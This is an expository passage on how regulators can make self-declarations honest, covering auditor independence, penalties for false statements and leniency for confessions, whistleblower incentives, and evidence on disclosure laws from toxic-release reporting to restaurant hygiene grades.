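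The farm had the final say over who audited it and knew well in advance when the auditor was coming. It didn't have to fix any problems he found, and the auditing firm didn't report even serious ones to the authorities. After an earlier audit, the firm's president had advised the farm to replace its cooling equipment, so an auditor who criticized the replacement would have been criticizing his own boss's advice. The farm had bought used machinery designed for potatoes, which FDA later named as a probable cause of the outbreak.

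At least one fault came from the checklist rather than a conflict of interest. The auditor recorded that the farm wasn't adding disinfectant to its wash water, which FDA considered another probable cause. This barely affected the score because the firm graded farms on industry standards and binding regulations, not on FDA's nonbinding guidance. A randomly chosen auditor using the same checklist would have reached the same score.

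*Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain et al., 2013) describes similar failures. The Peanut Corporation of America got a "superior" rating in March 2008, less than a year before *Salmonella* in its products sickened 691 people and killed nine. The company knew when the auditor was coming. He was an expert on fresh produce and didn't know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. But state inspectors, whom the company didn't pay, also found only minor problems. In 2010 an Iowa egg producer with a "superior" rating recalled 500 million eggs after an outbreak of about 2,000 illnesses.

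These cases don't prove that food audits are useless, because nearly everyone passes them. The company behind the Jensen Farms audits had a 97% pass rate, according to Food Safety News' *Democrats Urge FDA to Reform Third Party Auditing System*. Suppose that of 10,000 food plants, 9,700 pass and each have a 0.1% risk of causing an outbreak, while 300 fail and each have a 1% risk. We should then expect 9.7 outbreaks from plants that passed and 3 from plants that failed. About three-quarters of outbreaks would come from plants that had passed, even though the audits were quite good at identifying risky plants.

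Testing whether food audits work would require comparing outbreak rates at plants with high and low scores, and Powell and colleagues knew of no study that had done so. They cite a study of over 160,000 government restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and the rest. Restaurants don't choose their government inspectors, so an inspector's independence isn't enough to make scores predict illness.

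### Designing the audit market

A designer can change who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the auditor's work.

| Option | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns auditors at random | Part of the successful Gujarat package | Needs enough qualified auditors, some of whom won't know the company's business |
| A pooled, flat fee | Part of the Gujarat package; auditors reported 8% fewer violations when factories or their agents paid | Someone has to collect the money and set a fee that covers the work |
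| Rotation | Returning auditors reported 4% fewer violations, but a three-year limit didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest | Each new auditor has to learn the business again |
| Backchecks, or inspections of auditors | Part of the Gujarat package; foreign auditors open to US inspection seem to do better work | The regime pays for some work twice |
| Accuracy pay | Reported pollution jumped when it began in Gujarat | Needs backchecks, and a quantity that two people can measure the same way |

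Backchecks are probably the best place to start, since they show whether auditors are reporting accurately. A regulator can backcheck 100 audits without changing anything else. If the auditors' reports match the backchecks, the regulator can leave the audit market as it is. If the reports are systematically too favorable, as in Gujarat, it has good grounds for taking the choice of auditor away from companies.

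The full package need not be very expensive. Suppose 1,000 companies each need a $10,000 audit, and the regulator backchecks 20% of the audits at the same price. The audits would cost $10 million and the backchecks $2 million, so a levy of $12,000 per company would cover both. Companies that now buy cheap audits would pay much more, but much of the increase would fund measurements their auditors had been skipping.

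Duflo and colleagues suggest that for complex clients, the regulator can assign an auditor for several years instead of one. A large bank's accounts, for example, take a long time to learn. The auditor still has no reason to please the client if the client can't dismiss the auditor early or influence who comes next.

Some audits also involve judgments that nobody can check by repeating a measurement, such as whether a company is likely to survive the year. In those cases, the regulator can have a second expert review the auditor's evidence and reasoning. But two honest experts may disagree, so paying auditors based on whether the reviewer agrees would reward them for guessing what the reviewer thinks.

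The Jensen Farms audit also shows why rules should cover what auditors check and what else they sell. The regulator should set the standard that auditors apply, or at least make them state which one they used. It should also bar them from auditing their own advice, as India's 2025 rules do. Auditors who find a serious danger should have to tell the regulator as well as the company.

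## Attaching liability to false statements and leniency to confessions

An auditor who catches a false declaration deters other companies only if someone is then penalized for it. The designer therefore has to decide what the law punishes.

Suppose a valve at a chemical plant leaks 3,000 pounds of solvent, violating the plant's permit. The plant could then commit a second violation by reporting only 300 pounds (a false statement), by leaving the solvent out of an otherwise accurate report (an omission), or by not filing a report. Each of these four violations can carry its own penalty, and each penalty encourages a different kind of evasion.

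| What the law punishes | What an honest plant does | What an evasive plant does |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Checks its figures | Says less, or says it vaguely |
| An omission | Looks for anything it missed | Lists everything, relevant or not |
| Missing the filing | Files on time | Files something thin on time |
| The leak itself | Fixes the valve | Hides the leak, or avoids finding it |

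The penalty needed to deter lying depends on the penalty for the conduct being reported. Suppose the fine for the leak is $200,000 and a false report adds only $10,000. A plant that tells the truth pays $200,000 for certain, while a plant that lies pays $210,000 if the regulator catches it and nothing otherwise. Lying is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of getting caught is above about 95%. If a false report adds $1.8 million instead, the chance only has to exceed 10%. Legislators who raise the penalty for bad conduct should therefore also raise the penalty for lying about it.

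Lawsuits over misstatements can make companies disclose less, while lawsuits over insufficient disclosure can make them disclose more, according to research described by the American Accounting Association. Even a warning can count as a misstatement. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024) reports that some courts hold that describing something as a risk implies it hasn't happened yet. A company that warns that hackers "could" steal its customers' data may therefore be liable if they already have.

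### Signing the accounts

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a statement with each annual and quarterly report saying that they have reviewed it and that, as far as they know, it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is willful.

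False accounts were already illegal before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who has signed a report can't easily claim that he never read it, but he can still claim that his staff deceived him. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said he hadn't known about it, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

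In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no unusual movement in share prices in response. Beverly Hirtle (2006) found a small rise for banks in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so investors may learn more from a bank executive's oath. The lack of a reaction elsewhere is hard to interpret, because investors may have thought the oath was worthless or may already have known which companies to trust.

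The law seems to have changed how companies reached their profit targets. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, 2008) found that after 2002 companies relied less on accounting choices to raise their reported profits and more on real decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An executive can honestly certify the resulting accounts, though the company may be worse off than if he had adjusted the books. We can't attribute this shift to the signature alone, because the Act changed many other things at the same time and the scandals that led to it had already frightened managers.

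### New rules without new enforcement

From 2005, the European Union required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules that many other countries adopted around the same time. Early studies found that shares became easier to trade afterwards, and the new rules were a plausible explanation.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, asked whether enforcement could explain the improvement. They surveyed regulators, accountants and academics to find out when each of 56 countries had substantially changed how it enforced reporting rules between 2001 and 2009, for example by setting up a new supervisor or reviewing companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. They looked at liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can buy and sell shares. Dealers charge more to trade a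 share when they fear the other side knows something they don't, so better information should make trading cheaper.

Liquidity rose by 18% to 23% in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which all strengthened enforcement as the new rules took effect. There was little evidence of a benefit in countries that adopted the rules without changing enforcement, even those with strong legal systems.

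Two further comparisons help to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of enforcement. Some companies had voluntarily switched to IFRS years earlier, so the mandate barely changed their accounts. Their shares also became easier to trade, but only in countries that had strengthened enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting IFRS, and shares became easier to trade there too.

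Christensen and colleagues warn that other reforms, such as stricter regulation of auditors, may have accompanied the changes in enforcement and contributed to the effect. Enforcement might also help only where good accounting rules are in place, and Japan already had a developed set of its own. But the study is a strong warning against relying on a better reporting standard while leaving the inspectorate as it is.

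### Lawsuits and risk warnings

Private lawsuits can do some of a regulator's work. A 1995 American law protects companies from suits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts come with "meaningful cautionary statements". Courts have refused this protection to companies whose warnings stayed the same while their risks changed. The law therefore gave companies a reason to write specific, current warnings ten years before the SEC made risk warnings compulsory in 2005.

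The reward should matter most to companies that expect to be sued. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) compared 181 companies at high risk of a lawsuit with 112 at low risk, from 1996 to 2010. At the high-risk companies, the median warning grew from 265 words to 6,602. At the low-risk companies, it never exceeded 600 words before the mandate, then rose sharply.

Since length is a poor guide to quality, they also measured how much each company copied from its previous year's warning. They split both texts into overlapping runs of three words and calculated

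resemblance = runs found in both texts ÷ runs found in either text

"We depend on one supplier" and "We depend on two suppliers" each contain three runs of three words. They share one of the five different runs, "we depend on", so their resemblance is 1/5, or 0.2. Identical texts score 1. Warnings from two unrelated companies typically score about 0.01. A company's warning typically scored 0.61 against its own previous one in the high-risk group and 0.77 in the low-risk group. Both groups copied a lot, but the companies with more to fear from a lawsuit copied less.

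Before the mandate, the high-risk companies' warnings were also more informative than the low-risk companies' about how much the share price would swing in the following year. Afterwards, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The mandate had brought the low-risk companies closer to the others, although their copying returned to its earlier level soon after they wrote the first compulsory version.

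Companies that attract lawsuits tend to be volatile and have more to warn about, and statistical controls may not fully account for this. Still, the pattern fits the incentives. Legal protection that depends on specific warnings can persuade companies that fear lawsuits to write them, but other companies will write little until a rule requires more.

The mandate may also have encouraged companies to say more about their plans. Research described by HKUST (2022) compared companies that had already published risk warnings with companies that started only when the rule required it. The second group issued more forecasts after 2005, apparently because their managers thought the warnings would protect them in court.

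SEC chair Paul Atkins has suggested protecting the risk warnings in companies' annual reports from some lawsuits. Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes the idea as still conceptual, with no formal rule under way. The protection could shorten those reports, but it might leave investors less prepared for broad disruptions that companies could foresee.

### Penalties for candor

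Most companies that restated their accounts because of weak controls had not disclosed the weakness beforehand. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examines what happened afterwards to the companies that had disclosed their weaknesses and to those that had not. The law requires managers to disclose such weaknesses, so we would expect the companies that had not disclosed them to fare worse.

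Companies that hadn't reported a serious weakness before restating their accounts fared the same as or better than those that had. Of 659 companies that restated, 134 had reported a weakness in advance and 525 hadn't. According to the journal publisher's summary, the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, companies that had reported one were 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action, 15 to 26% more likely to replace a top manager within a year, and 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors. The SEC was about 6% more likely to take action against them, though Rice and colleagues consider that evidence weaker.

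The comparisons adjust for the size and length of the misstatement and for how far the share price fell, so bigger errors at the candid companies don't alone explain the pattern. It also held among cases with signs of deliberate misreporting. The likely reason is that a manager who has admitted a weakness can't later claim he didn't know about it, and the people suing him can use the disclosure as evidence.

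But this study, like Rice and Weber's earlier one, leaves out companies that admitted a weakness and repaired it in time. Those companies would have escaped all these penalties, perhaps because they were candid. So the results show why a manager who doubts he can fix a weakness in time might keep quiet, but they don't show that disclosure is a mistake for managers in general.

A regulator can reduce this incentive by giving companies credit for an earlier admission and bringing cases against those that falsely said their controls worked. Rice and colleagues favor stricter enforcement but acknowledge that it would be hard, because deciding whether a control is good enough takes a lot of judgment.

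### Leniency for polluters

EPA's Audit Policy explicitly offers leniency to companies that confess. It began in 1995, after several firms had received large fines for violations that they reported themselves and that regulators might never have found. For example, the brewer Coors discovered that beer spilled during production was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol, and Colorado's environmental agency then sought more than $1 million from it.

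EPA's fines have two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other punishes the company according to the violation's gravity. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes EPA's original terms for companies that reported their own violations. EPA would drop the whole punitive part if a company found a violation through systematic checks, reported it within 21 days and corrected it within 60. If the company found the violation some other way, EPA would cut the punitive part by 75%. The offer excluded repeated violations and any that caused serious harm.

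Pfaff and colleagues compared the violations that companies confessed between 1994 and 1999 with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the confessed violations but only 17.0% of the others. In one batch of 600 confessed violations, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which hadn't told local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Confessed violations would also have drawn lower fines even without the discount for confessing, which suggests they were less serious.

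The structure of the fines may explain much of this. Here are two invented violations, each eligible for the full discount.

| | Delayed pollution filter | Missing form |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved by the violation | $40,000 | $500 |
| Punitive part of the fine | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of confessing | $40,000 | $500 |
| Fine if EPA finds it first | $140,000 | $20,500 |
| Chance of detection above which confessing is cheaper | 29% | 2.4% |

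A plant that delayed its filter should confess only if it thinks EPA has at least a 29% chance of catching it, while a plant that forgot a form should confess even if the chance is tiny. EPA may also waive the $500 as too small to collect, according to Mondaq's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation Under the Trump Administration*, in which case confessing to the missing form costs nothing. Companies also find missing forms more easily than leaks. Whichever of these reasons matters most, the number of confessions is a poor measure of how much pollution a regulator's leniency has prevented.

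Regulators can still use confessions to judge which companies to trust. Many voluntary programs ask a company only to sign a code of conduct, which a bad company can do as easily as a good one. Admitting a violation is harder. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that confessed violations and committed to policing themselves then improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators inspected these companies less, and the improvement suggests that this was justified.

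In an earlier draft, Toffel and Short (2008) found that this depended on a plant's history. After plants with clean records joined, they had fewer accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators gave them an "inspection holiday". Plants with poor records showed no clear improvement, and regulators kept watching them about as closely as before.

Inspections also seem to make self-policing work better. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Those that had promised under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to follow through, perhaps because they mainly wanted to end the threat. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008),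 the same researchers found that plants were more likely to confess if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure, although other research on the policy has not found this link.

A regulator can easily offer too much leniency. Many American states passed their own laws in the 1990s, some of which kept companies' internal audits confidential or gave companies immunity for violations they confessed. Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. Confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, but sweeping immunity raised it, as one would expect when confession carries no penalty. *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, a theoretical paper by Sarah Stafford, finds a similar risk in rewarding confession with fewer future inspections. This reward encourages companies to look for accidental violations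 and report them, but under some conditions companies will confess instead of complying in the first place.

EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026) counts 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, and 2,127 concluded civil cases, the most in nine years. Former officials told E&E News that the Biden administration deserved the credit (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* finds that the agency concluded historically few cases in court and that the administrative cases it favored brought much lighter penalties. The two accounts can both be right. For a plant deciding whether to confess, the size of the likely fine matters as well as the number of cases, so many small fines may not deter a plant with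 an expensive violation.

### Missing clinical trial results

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Doctors need the results of failed trials as well as successful ones, but sponsors have less reason to publish the failures. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, so a year's delay could cost a sponsor more than $3.6 million.

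Missing results should be among the easiest violations to catch, because ClinicalTrials.gov shows which trials have ended and which have posted results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that sponsors had reported on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, or 41%. Including late reports, the share was 64% by the time of the study. Compliance had stopped improving in mid-2018.

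The government had not fined anyone, so *F* in the deterrence condition was zero, even though *p* could have been close to 1 at almost no cost. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rules took effect.

Many sponsors reported anyway. Drug and device companies complied more often than universities and hospitals, and sponsors that ran many trials complied much more often than those that ran few. This suggests that some results were late because small institutions lacked the staff to report them. A reminder may be enough for those institutions, but sponsors that want to hide bad results need to face a fine. The study measured whether and when results were posted, not whether they were accurate.

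### Insiders

Most false declarations can't be checked against a public list, and the people who know what is missing are usually employees. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. It credited employees with 17% of cases, journalists and industry-specific regulators with 13% each, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%.

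These shares cover only the frauds that came to light, and nobody knows who might have exposed the rest. They also exclude frauds that auditors prevented. Still, the study shows that a regime that relies only on official checkers loses one of its best sources of information about fraud.

Speaking up often seriously harms an employee's career. In 82% of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. Many colleagues must have known something and decided not to speak up.

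Money appears to make employees more willing to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American health care, so health care employees can often claim such a reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large. They also found no sign that the rewards had produced more frivolous suits.

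Evidence on legal protection alone is less encouraging. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act made it illegal to retaliate against employees who report securities fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no rise afterwards in the share of frauds that employees exposed, though with only about two years of data. A worker who wins his job back after a long legal fight has still lost income and probably some friendships. Reducing the financial risk may help more. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers filed more safety complaints when their states raised unemployment benefits.

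In 2010 Congress extended whistleblower rewards to securities fraud. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. A percentage is a weaker incentive where a false declaration brings only a small fine. A worker who knows that his plant reports only half its emissions would earn little from a share of a $20,000 penalty, so the regulator would have to offer a fixed sum.

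Some employees who know about a violation also took part in it. Angelucci and Han model this case and find that the best policy gives companies a partial amnesty when their employees confess. Employers then have reason to encourage confessions, and because the amnesty is only partial, they still have reason to prevent violations. An employee who confesses should also face a smaller penalty than he could expect from staying silent. Without that reduction, an engineer who signed a false emissions report on his manager's orders has as much reason to hide it as the manager does.

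## Making sure someone acts on what is declared

Many disclosure laws rely on people who can't impose a fine, unlike the regulator a whistleblower can go to. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), for example, doesn't penalize a plant for reporting large releases. Any pressure on the plant has to come from its neighbors, its investors and the local newspaper, and they often do nothing when they see the number.

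Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined 18 disclosure policies to find out why some changed companies' behavior and others didn't. In their account, a policy works only if someone notices the information, understands it, has an alternative to what they were doing, and acts. The company then has to see or expect that response and decide that improving is better than putting up with it.

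Suppose a company sells detergent to 20,000 households and makes $30 a year from each. A new law requires it to list the detergent's toxic ingredients on a website. Thirty percent of customers see the list, half of those understand it, 60% of those can buy a safer brand nearby, and half of those switch. The company therefore loses 4.5% of its customers (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), or 900 households, and $27,000 a year. It will change the recipe if doing so costs less than losing those customers. If the law instead required the list on the front of the bottle, and 90% of customers saw it there, the company would lose $81,000 a year. But it would lose nothing, however clear the label was, if nobody sold a safer brand.

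A company that expects to lose 900 customers may change its recipe before the list appears, and then nobody has a reason to switch. A researcher who looked only at sales would wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

Policies fail at different points in this chain. American employers must give workers a data sheet on each hazardous chemical they use, but research that Fung and colleagues cite found that workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets said. Those who did understand them might still find it hard to change jobs. In 2002 the US government began announcing the level of terrorist threat as a color. Everyone heard the announcements, but millions of people didn't know what to do about them. Large companies must give 60 days' notice before closing a plant. Workers understand the notice, but by then their managers have usually made the decision.

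People can also respond in a way that defeats the purpose of the law. A shopper who reads a nutrition label may switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which does not improve his heart health.

### Investors

Investors should be easy to reach, since they look for information and can sell a share in seconds. When EPA first released TRI figures in 1989, the companies that had reported lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, according to a 1995 study by James Hamilton. Investors could have had purely financial reasons to sell, since high releases can be a sign of future cleanup costs, lawsuits or stricter regulation.

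Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. The fall in share price may have prompted the cuts, but regulators, employees and journalists saw the same emissions figures as investors, and a company with a surprisingly high total could expect pressure from all of them. Such a company may also have had more inexpensive ways to cut emissions. Some of the reported cuts may not have been real, since the companies estimated their own emissions.

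Some managers may not have needed any outside pressure. Fung and colleagues report that executives who had to sign their companies' TRI reports said that signing made them focus on their total pollution for the first time. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, a 2013 article, found that investors' reactions to the figures varied by industry.

Investors are much worse at using long documents than a single number. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports with those from a year earlier. One of their measures works like Nelson and Pritchard's resemblance score, but compares single words instead of three-word sequences.

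Changes in wording usually meant bad news. In a working-paper version covering 1995 to 2014, Cohen and colleagues classed 86% of the changes as negative in tone. Yet share prices did not react significantly when the reports came out. Shares in companies that had changed their reports fell behind over the following months, as the problems showed up in the news or in the companies' profits. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the fewest changes and bet against those with the most would have earned up to 7% a year more than standard measures of risk could explain. The figure was over 22% when the investor used only changes in the section on risks, but this is the highest of many estimates and so probably overstates the return.

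The medical company Baxter, for example, used the word "recall" 50% more often in its annual report for 2009, filed on February 23, 2010, than in the previous one. In the earlier report, it had warned of possible "additional charges" related to a pump that delivers drugs to patients. In the new one, it warned of "substantial additional charges". The share price didn't react. Two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening their rules on such pumps, and soon afterwards that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

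Few investors seem to have read closely enough to notice. Cohen and colleagues cite research finding that investors downloaded the average annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times just after its release, though some will have read it elsewhere. The average report also became about six times as long over the period.

Investors missed less when they could easily compare the two years' reports. The delayed price movement was smaller for reports that many investors had downloaded together with the previous year's, and investors also missed less when the text itself compared the two years. A regulator could therefore make long declarations more useful, at little cost, by requiring a copy that marks every change since the last version.

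### Neighbors, customers and workers

People who live near a chemical plant may have more at stake than its shareholders, but they are less likely to study its emissions. Fung and colleagues point out that home buyers rarely see TRI data when choosing a house, and that untrained readers struggle to judge risk from pounds of a chemical. Earlier research had found that households didn't act on the data at all, but Sanders found from house prices that people revised their beliefs about local pollution when the TRI expanded.

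Local newspapers can read some disclosures on other people's behalf. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that a plant's emissions received more press coverage when more newspapers were nearby.

Under a 1996 law, American water suppliers must give customers a report on the contaminants they found and any rules they broke. Larger suppliers have to mail the report, so their customers don't need to look for it. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimate that the mailing requirement led the larger suppliers to cut their violations by 30% to 44%, and their more severe health violations by at least 40%.

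This effect is surprisingly large, because households usually can't switch water suppliers. But they can complain, and public officials who answer to voters run many water systems. Managers may also have fixed problems early to avoid having to report them to every customer. Some of the fall could have come from changes in testing, since suppliers take many of the samples themselves. Even so, disclosure can work when customers can't leave, as long as they can put pressure on the supplier.

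Publishing old information in a new place can also change behavior. American mines' safety records were already public when a 2010 law required SEC-registered mine owners to include them in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with other mines and found that the requirement was associated with about 11% fewer safety citations and 11% fewer injuries. Productivity also seems to have fallen, probably because working more safely takes longer. Share prices reacted when companies disclosed citations, so investors had apparently overlooked some of the information before then, and the executives who put the records into the reports may have overlooked it too.

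The largest effects come from press releases about companies that had broken safety rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year. In 2009 OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) measured the effect of this publicity by comparing what happened at other workplaces nearby after fines on either side of the cutoff. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to be the subject of a press release.

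After a press release about one workplace's fine, violations fell by 73% at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km. By comparison, *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same workplace. Managers seem to have responded more to reading about a neighbor's fine than they would have to an inspection of their own workplace.

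Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, because a release affects many workplaces. In slides from 2022, he reports that workplaces up to 50 km away improved about 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one. If there were 280 such workplaces, the combined effect would equal that of 210 inspections. The exact figure deserves some caution, since a 2017 draft of the paper put it at 40 or more inspections.

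The companies that improved had not lost customers or received bad publicity themselves, so they must have been trying to avoid something. Johnson concludes that employers were worried about their workers, because the improvement appeared only where labor unions were strong. Fear of OSHA's fines, which many managers may not have known about, would not explain that pattern, since the fines were the same everywhere. Workers who read that a nearby factory had no guardrails may ask about the guardrails in their own, and a union makes them harder to ignore. Places with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

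The press releases described inspectors' findings. Companies that write their own reports can choose gentler words, so publicizing self-declarations would probably have less effect unless somebody checked them first.

### Food labels

A food label can work by changing what shoppers buy or by changing what manufacturers sell. Suppose shoppers buy equal amounts of two cereals, one with 40 grams of sugar per 100 grams and the other with 20, so the average is 30. After a labeling law, the sweeter cereal's share falls to 40%, which brings the average down to 28. Its manufacturer then cuts the sugar to 30 grams, and the average falls to 24. Shoppers account for 2 grams of the 6-gram fall and the manufacturer for 4. (Counting the manufacturer's change first would give it credit for 5 grams, so the split is only approximate.)

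Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined 60 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019). They found that labeling reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6% and total fat intake by 10.6%. It also led manufacturers to cut the trans fat in their products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%.

The trans fat result rests on only three studies, and manufacturers had other reasons to remove trans fat, including lawsuits and bans. But it makes sense that they changed this ingredient most, because they could replace it without shoppers tasting much difference, whereas a soup with much less salt may not sell. The rounding rule also let American companies claim "0 grams" without removing all the trans fat.

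In 2016 Chile began requiring black warning labels on the front of packaged foods exceeding limits for sugar, calories and some other nutrients. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) found that shoppers switched from labeled to unlabeled products, mostly when the label was on a product they had wrongly believed to be healthy. People might learn something new from a warning on granola, for example, whereas most already know that chocolate cereal is unhealthy.

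Manufacturers also reformulated many products, and a cluster of them ended up just below the limits. Barahona and colleagues estimate that the labels gave consumers a benefit equal to 1.8% of their spending, and that the manufacturers' response increased the benefit. Reformulation helps even people who never read a label. But a manufacturer that only wants to avoid the warning has no reason to go further below the limit, so the regulator's choice of limit largely determines how much sugar manufacturers remove.

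### The dispute over restaurant grades

The best-known success story about disclosure is now in serious doubt. In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. Government inspectors assign the grades, so they are not self-declarations. But conditions are favorable for disclosure to work, because customers see the grade at the door, know what it means and can usually eat somewhere else.

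Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that the restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores, made customers more sensitive to hygiene and reduced hospitalizations for foodborne illness by an estimated 20%. Fung and colleagues used the scheme as a model of good design, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted grading after Jin and Leslie's study appeared. Officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) examined in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

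Jin and Leslie's estimate started from a comparison between Los Angeles and the rest of California:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of state after − rest of state before)

If hospitalizations per 100,000 people fell from 5.0 to 4.0 in Los Angeles and stayed at 3.5 in the rest of the state, the estimated effect would be −1.0, or 20% of the original rate in Los Angeles. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that affected the whole state equally, such as a new national food safety rule, but not of something that affected only Southern California.

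The largest *Salmonella* outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state in the early 1990s and peaked in 1994. Its main source seems to have been a large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they don't include the peak. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling from that peak when the county introduced the grades, while Northern California had never had the outbreak.

Ho and colleagues collected hospital records going back to 1983. As a placebo test, they applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California, where it should have shown no effect because none had changed their grading policies. They found nearly the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles.

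Ho and colleagues also found a problem with the original study's second comparison group, patients with digestive disorders that food doesn't cause, such as ulcers. The statistical model wrongly assumed that these disorders and foodborne illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its Southern California neighbors, the effect of the grades disappeared.

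Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospitalizations had still fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but agreed that the difference was not significant when they used only Southern California for comparison. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave several reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers over 55,000 square miles, and few people in San Diego drive to Los Angeles for dinner. With the original method, the full effect also appears across the region in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the county's more than 20,000 restaurants. Any real effect should have started in Los Angeles and spread slowly, so the outbreak explains the data much better.

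The grades may have reduced illness slightly, but the evidence can't separate a small benefit from the end of the outbreak. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings about inspection scores and customers, so those may well be right. But higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, because an inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner business may overlook a dirty shelf. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group founded by Fung, Graham and Weil, cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

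More favorable evidence comes from New York City, which adopted grades in 2010. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared *Salmonella* infections in the city with those in the rest of the state. The same kind of comparison went wrong in California, so this one needs the same checks. Before copying a disclosure scheme that appears successful, anyone considering it should check whether the same method also shows an improvement in places that had no scheme.

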